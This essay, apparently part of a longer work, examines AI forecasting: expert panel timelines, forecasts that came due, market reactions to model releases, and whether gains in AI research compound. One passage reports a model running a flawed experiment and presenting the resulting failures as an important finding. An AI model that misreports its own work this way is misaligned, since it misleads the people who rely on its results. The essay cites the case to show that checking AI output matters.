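The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, now surveys a larger panel repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. About 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, also take part. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at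 the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in about 2057. (This is approximate, since medians from different questions do not combine exactly.)

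FRI's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier. But the panel includes many people who do not work on AI, and a majority might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. Both could make the date later, so it does not show that experts had become more sceptical since the survey that gave 2047.

FRI could measure changes of mind more directly with another question, about how important AI will be by 2040, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one.

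A more recent survey asked AI researchers what they want rather than what they expect. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of those 38 questions were about results that AI has since achieved. The table shows how likely the forecasters thought each result was.

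| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models raised all the scores together. Forecasters who misjudged the models once would have been wrong four times. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

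The same tournament provides no evidence that forecasters underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and so did the median of all forecasts, although it was more accurate than most individuals.

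A different group did well on AI benchmarks in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media account. The figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
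| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

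Forecasters made their largest mistakes about revenue and public opinion. The starting figure for revenue was several months old, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

These were different people from the earlier forecasters, so their results don't show that forecasters learned from the surprises since 2022. Half of them expected machines better than humans at every task by 2030, so they were already unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. A year of benchmark scores therefore did little to settle the disagreement about when such machines will arrive. Some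 people who expect them later predict the same scores but doubt that a high score means a model can do a job.

Over a longer period, most forecasts were again too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated that progress, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Todd, who had been accused of believing company hype, was also too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

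Overestimates are common in forecasts about how people will use AI. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. One of the wrong forecasts was that AI agents would make more than 5 per cent of a major retailer's online sales by 2026. But most of the forecasts are that something will happen, so nearly every wrong one is an overestimate. The list leaves out events that its writers never thought of, so it cannot count them as underestimates.

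### The mathematics of 2026

In August and September 2025, FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 per cent and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations.

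These forecasts are not wrong yet, because of how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) worded the question. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed the rule and gave only 2 per cent for 2027. Experts who gave 10 per cent had probably overlooked it and were forecasting a proof by the end of 2027, and the proof came more than a year before then.

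The panel's reasons are more informative than its numbers. People who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That base rate was reasonable for mathematicians without capable AI, but not if AI was about to become good at mathematics. They also argued that such problems need deep new concepts, whereas AI was good at applying known techniques. People who gave high probabilities often relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. Mayland put 40 per cent on 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly for this reason. The first solution came from a rival company, 20 months after Hassabis's statement.

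Forecasts from small groups are hard to interpret. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI will independently solve one of the problems and publish the proof in a journal. With 17 forecasters the median was December 2035, and with 18 Metaculus gave August 2035. In a group this small, one new forecast can move the median by months without any news about AI. An unchanged median is also ambiguous, because forecasters may have considered the news and dismissed it or never returned to the question.

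In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the debate with Christiano and Yudkowsky, made ten predictions for the year. She gave five an 80 per cent chance of coming true by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20 per cent chance. She scored them in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that summer's mathematical olympiad, which she had thought likely. It had also proved results good enough for a leading mathematics journal, which she had thought unlikely, though it was unclear whether AI could write the paper without help. Her prediction that an AI would organise a wedding had not yet come true.

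Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten would be met by December. In August she counted two of the easier ones as met, another as probably met, and the journal paper as arguable. That is roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect with a third of the year left. The main surprise was how far ahead of everything else mathematics had moved.

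### Too slow, then too fast?

Good forecasters should not be able to predict their own revisions. If Mayland expects next year's evidence to raise his estimate, he should raise it now. In the interview he guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it, which suggests that his estimate of 40 per cent was lower than he really believed.

In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko tested how forecasters respond to news by comparing revisions of economic forecasts with the errors that followed. If the outcome is usually above the forecast after an upward revision, the forecasters revised too little. Average forecasts of inflation showed this pattern. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters more often revised too much. Both findings can be true because each forecaster may overreact to the news they have seen without knowing what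 news others have seen.

FRI's panel seems to have revised its expectations too little on at least one question. At the start of the survey in April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability, by METR's measure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts also thought a model was as likely as not to reach eight hours by 2030. That is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, and at the historical pace of one doubling every seven months, a model would get there in early 2027. The experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, as the solar modellers had.

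Overcorrection leaves a different trace. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, lowers this to 20 per cent and then raises it to 60. After two large changes of mind, the forecaster is hardly more certain than at the start. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that this should be rare. If *p* is the probability at each date, then on average

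sum of squared revisions = *p*(1 − *p*) at the start − *p*(1 − *p*) at the end.

In the example, the left side is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, while the right side is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. A single gap like this could be bad luck, but a forecaster who shows it repeatedly is overreacting.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, may be an example of how forecasters revise their expectations. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over AI research in 2027. The group moved its forecasts to later dates that year, then to earlier ones again in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made them only slightly earlier, but in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers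 than its AI ones. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent.

The November revision relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group has probably overcorrected if the figure is near 1.3, but even the new dates may be too late if it is near 3.

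### Bond yields after a model release

Bond prices might show what investors in general believe about AI, including the many who own no AI shares. In a standard model of saving, the real interest rate is

*r* = δ + *x* + γ*g* − γ²σ²/2.

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, σ measures uncertainty about that growth, and *x* is the yearly chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless. People's impatience is δ, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher interest rate. People also save less if they think AI may kill them or make everything so plentiful that savings are pointless. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

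If γ is 2, half a percentage point of extra growth raises the interest rate by a full point. Uncertainty (σ) would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 7 per cent to cancel that. The model therefore suggests that long-term interest rates should rise when investors come to expect transformative AI.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. Around the other 13, yields changed less, and the changes were not statistically significant.

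A tenth of a point is a large move for such bonds, but many other things move them too. Andrews and Farboodi looked at up to 30 trading days on each side of a release, so an average trading day falls in about two of their windows. Three of the releases came in November and early December 2023, when yields were dropping steeply as investors began to expect interest-rate cuts. Because of such coincidences, they checked that no three events explained the pattern, and compared the real release dates with thousands of random sets of dates. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that random dates would produce an effect as strong about 4 per cent of the time with a window of 15 days on each side, and about 13 per cent of the time with 30. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time, gave 8 and 15 per cent. This is decent evidence of an effect, but far from conclusive.

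The meaning of the effect is even less clear. Under the standard model, the fall in yields implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for investors to respond to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the households that set bond prices worse off. It may enrich people who save much of their income and buy safe assets. Or it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In each case, yields could fall even as investors expected faster growth.

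Dan Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell after companies released closed models, which only they can run, but rose after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This could be because investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains more widely. The finding is evidence against any explanation in which all AI progress moves yields in the same direction.

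### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Share prices are harder still to interpret, because they depend on a company's profits as well as on interest rates. In a simple formula, a share is worth *D*/(*k* − *h*), where *D* is next year's dividend, *k* the return that investors require and *h* the growth rate of dividends. A dividend of 3, a required return of 8 per cent and growth of 5 per cent give a price of 100. Suppose AI adds half a point to growth everywhere, and interest rates rise by a full point as in the bond model. The price then falls by 14 per cent to 3/(0.09 − 0.055), or about 86, even though the economy is growing faster.

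The table shows how several kinds of news would usually affect an AI chipmaker's shares and long-term real interest rates.

| What investors come to expect | Chip maker's shares | Real interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth throughout the economy | up or down | up |
| Lower profits on chips | down | little change |
| More uncertain incomes | usually down | down |
| A higher chance of catastrophe | down | up |

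On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its value, or about $589 billion, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to match the best American reasoning models at a much lower cost. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia might sell fewer. Other share prices that day support this reading. Vistra, an electricity company that investors expected to supply data centres, fell by 28 per cent, while Apple, which uses AI but does not sell the chips, rose by about 3 per cent. Investors seem to have expected profits to move from companies that supply chips and power for AI to companies that use it.

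Nvidia regained almost 9 per cent the next day. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon had both announced larger spending plans for the year. Nvidia's shares fell again in the spring, when the US government announced large tariffs, but reached a new record in June, and by the end of October the company was worth $5 trillion. Cheaper AI had not reduced the demand for chips. If each task needs a tenth as many chips but people run more than ten times as many tasks, chip sales rise.

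The recovery alone does not prove that investors overreacted. If they thought there was a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's value, a fall of 17 per cent was correct, and the shares had a two-in-three chance of recovering. The timing is better evidence of a mistake. DeepSeek published the model and a paper describing it on 20 January, and Nvidia's shares rose over the next three trading days. They fell sharply only after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. As with the LK-99 bets, the price changed more in response to public attention than to new evidence.

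Studies of many shares find that investors overreact to some news and underreact to other news. In 1985 Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler showed that shares which had done very badly for several years went on to beat the previous winners, as if investors had become too pessimistic about them. But when a company's earnings are a surprise, its share price tends to keep drifting in the same direction as the surprise for weeks, so investors react too little to that kind of news.

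### Promises that raise money

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente argued in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, that a promise about a technology turns into an obligation once enough people accept it. Engineers promise a result to get money, sponsors and rivals begin to plan for it, and the engineers have to deliver it. His best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years or so. Each chip maker expected its competitors to keep up, so they all treated the law as a timetable and kept it going for decades. Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, brought such work together in 2006 as the sociology of expectations.

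Borup and colleagues also took up an earlier finding by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed weapons designers. He found that people who work directly on a technology are often less certain of it than managers and investors one step away, who hear the promises but don't see the daily failures. AI forecasts only partly fit this pattern. The leaders of AI companies were more confident than outside experts, but by Todd's count they were also more accurate.

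A bold forecast can come true partly because it attracts money for the work. Investors who believed AI companies' forecasts, for example, paid for the chips that helped to fulfil them. But money cannot fulfil every forecast. Promises made in 1987 nearly tripled American spending on high-temperature superconductors, yet most hospital scanners still use the older kind of superconductor.

The consulting firm Gartner has claimed since 1995 that expectations follow a regular hype cycle, in which they rise to a peak, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. In AI, such episodes occurred after 1973, when Britain cut funding for AI research following a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Research later revived both times.

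The evidence that most technologies follow this path is weak. Van Lente and two colleagues compared high-temperature superconductors, gene therapy and internet telephony in 2013 and found peaks and troughs of quite different shapes. *The Economist* traced the technologies on Gartner's charts in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole cycle. It found that about six in ten of those that fall into disappointment do not recover. The theory is also hard to refute because it sets no fixed time for any stage, so a technology that never recovers can always count as one that has not recovered yet.

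Investors can also lose heavily on a technology that succeeds. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, while the length of the network more than doubled. Investors were right that people would travel by train, but companies had paid too much for lines that competed with one another. A crash in AI shares would likewise be poor evidence that forecasts of AI's capabilities had been too optimistic.

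## Whether transformative AI would reset expectations across science and industry

Most of the breakthroughs described so far changed beliefs about one problem and a few close to it. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did, might change beliefs about many unrelated problems at once. The argument that it would has four premises:

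1. AI's success in fields where answers are quick to check predicts its success in other fields.
2. AI can do the follow-up work after a breakthrough itself, so spillover speeds up.
3. Gains in AI research compound, because better AI helps people build still better AI.
4. Experiments, capital and regulation will not hold the results back for decades.

If all four premises are true, beliefs about what is feasible should shift in many fields within a few years. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. They are probably not independent, since an AI that could speed up its own development would probably be good at other things too. Even without compounding, beliefs could still shift over a few decades.

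### Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Patel

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an early version of the argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He expected this to take years rather than months because cells need time to grow and trials need time to run. But he thought a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and people could have made many of them much sooner. For example, biologists first saw CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

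In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but they estimated that the amount of thinking AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. If AI did 1 per cent as much research as people this year, at that rate it would do 25 per cent as much next year and more than six times as much the year after. This calculation assumes that AI can do the same work as human researchers, which is much of what critics dispute.

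The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of those critics until recently, arguing for a year and a half that AI models were less useful at work than they seemed because they lacked basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

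Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from school competitions. Gold at the mathematical olympiad followed in 2025, and the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Patel also cites signs that AI companies are using their own models much more. Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000.

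Patel infers from mathematics to AI research, not directly to medicine or engineering. He expects automated AI researchers to build systems that are good at everything else. He thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, and most conjectures matter to them only because they may lead to new ideas. An AI company mainly wants a method that improves its models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Trying thousands of small ideas is therefore more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

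His example is the transformer, the design published in 2017 that underlies today's language models. Researchers already knew that its main ingredient, attention, could pass information across long texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks the transformer could have been invented two years earlier. An AI that persistently combined known ideas might have done so. This example resembles Amodei's point about CRISPR and has the same weakness, which is that it is much easier to see which old ideas fit together after somebody has combined them.

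### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a program can check a proof, which also makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Success there may therefore be weak evidence that AI will succeed in fields without such a check.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that even in mathematics, AI has automated only one part of the work. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he points out that eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculation, which machines took over without ending the subject. He ranks asking good questions and opening new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces, above proof. He says that someone could have explained the main ideas of curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them.

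Ord argues that proving things faster, however fast, cannot replace asking good questions. With 100 symbols, there are 10^160 possible lines of 80 symbols, most of them nonsense. A machine that processed a million lines a second until the last stars burned out, in about 10^14 years, would finish all the lines of 13 symbols but not those of 14. People somehow find the important questions while skipping nearly all of the others. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this, and no good benchmark for testing or training this ability. But he does not claim that AI can never learn it, and says the change may come very quickly.

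He wrote this in August 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. That result, the proof of the unique games conjecture and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis all settled questions that people had already asked, so they do not count against his claim. Patel replies that solving a Millennium Prize problem shows how much AI can do without being able to ask powerful questions. Outside mathematics, too, people have already posed plenty of clear problems for AI to work on, such as making a cheaper battery or a vaccine against HIV.

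In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things. Programmers have put their actual work online as code. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data does not help if the data do not exist. He also does not think companies can simulate the missing experience, because much of it depends on how customers, rivals and voters respond. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

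*Terence Tao* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast episode about how Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion, points out another difficulty: a correct idea can take decades or even millennia to confirm, and may predict worse than its rival in the meantime. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, but he kept circular motions, and his tables were hardly more accurate than the old ones. Kepler's ellipses corrected this inaccuracy in 1609. In 1838, astronomers first measured the tiny yearly shift in a star's position caused by the Earth's motion. An AI that kept only the changes that improved its predictions might have rejected Copernicus's theory.

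According to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, AI could plausibly be vastly better than people at mathematics but worse at most office jobs for several years. World economic growth could then stay below 10 per cent a year.

Tests on ordinary work support this objection. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six newer models met the standard on any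 task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So a model's scores on quickly checked tests were a poor guide to how well it would do this work. The results are also consistent with fast improvement, since Anthropic's best model had scored 65 per cent a month earlier, if the two sets of scores are comparable.

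OpenAI's work on proteins is better evidence for the premise, because only laboratory tests can show whether a designed protein works. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human proteins, including PD-L1, a target of several cancer drugs. A partner company tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target. At that rate, a laboratory that tested 30 designs would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds.

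However, specialised biology models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, so the general model did only part of the work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the result with 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough because only three of the five targets were the same. In a second round, the models rewrote the binding parts of existing antibodies, and 66 per cent of the 272 fragments tested still attached to their targets. This task was easier because the original antibodies already worked. Binding is also far from enough to make a working drug, as Faisal notes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026). The experiments show that ability can carry over from text and code to at least one laboratory science, but they do not yet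 show that a general model is better there than the tools biologists already had.

### The work that AI leaves to people

AI already does some of the follow-up work in mathematics. Majdoddin used it to improve Anthropic's algorithm for logic puzzles, and others used it to extend the methods of the unit distance proof. In these cases AI helped with both the breakthrough and the spillover, and nobody had to wait for specialists to learn a new technique.

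Economists have a general reason to expect less from this elsewhere. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that the essential tasks people find hardest to improve may limit growth, however good they become at the others. Suppose a share *s* of the time a project takes goes on work that AI cannot speed up, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

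1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If *s* is 20 per cent and *k* is 10, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only 5 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology therefore requires that the work AI cannot speed up make up less than a tenth of the time biology takes today. Demirer and colleagues measured an example of the same effect in software, where the gains were smaller for releasing software than for writing code.

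The usual reply is that *s* keeps shrinking. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Firms can also rearrange the remaining work so that fewer people must approve each step.

But the tasks that remain may be the hardest to hand over, because they include checking whether the AI is right. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Anyone who trusted the report might have planned further experiments based on this mistake. Faster follow-up work would also spread such false breakthroughs faster, unless checking sped up as well.

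In mathematics a computer can take over that check, but readers may still not understand the result. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that proofs were always a stand-in for human understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from. If engineers and scientists need such explanations before they can use a theorem, people's reading speed could limit how fast new mathematics spreads to other fields. That limit would matter less if AI could apply the theorem itself.

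### Whether gains in AI research compound

The best outside evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

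The main public measure behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

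Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller on messier work. Still, the estimate was higher than some specialists had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

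Doubling overall progress would take a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to provide two thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.

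Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the speed of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she wants discovery to be two to three times as fast, which requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

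The square root is a strong assumption. If experiments instead take half of the time and AI cannot shorten them, the economists' formula applies with *s* equal to one half.

| Speed of researchers' labour | Discovery, by Cotra's square root | Discovery, if experiments take a fixed half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

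METR's estimate gives some help in choosing between them, but it is too uncertain to settle whether experiments are already the main limit on AI research. If overall progress has doubled and 80 per cent of the increase is due to AI, AI must have made discovery 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, which is impossible in the last column. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI must have made discovery about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, which is possible in both columns.

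Direct measurements of labour are still crude. Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a small trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the trial randomly assigned people to models, it is good evidence about the task it tested, but it compared two AI models and cannot show how much either helps compared with no AI.

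Gains from AI compound only if each improvement saves more time on the next one than the next one's greater difficulty adds, so AI could double the speed of progress without its gains compounding. Suppose AI takes a year to double in research ability, and each doubling makes it twice as fast at research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and the total time for any number of doublings never reaches four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes fifteen months and the third almost nineteen, so progress slows down.

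The need for experiments can reverse this result. Under Cotra's square-root rule, doubling an AI's speed makes discovery only about 1.41 times as fast. In the example where each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, each would then take about 6 per cent longer, so progress would gradually slow instead of exploding. Growth in computing power would help, but factories and power stations take time to build.

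Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to expect an explosion soon. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that within three years AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His forecasts are a serious objection to a reset within a few years, but a weaker objection to a reset at all. Someone who trains as a doctor or plans a reactor today would expect to still be working in 2040.

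Another doubt is whether AI can make the important discoveries in its own field. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is only one method, and an agent might find a different one more easily. But the result bears on Patel's comparison with mathematics, because the agents had a measurable goal and could try many ideas, and he expects AI to do well under those conditions. METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

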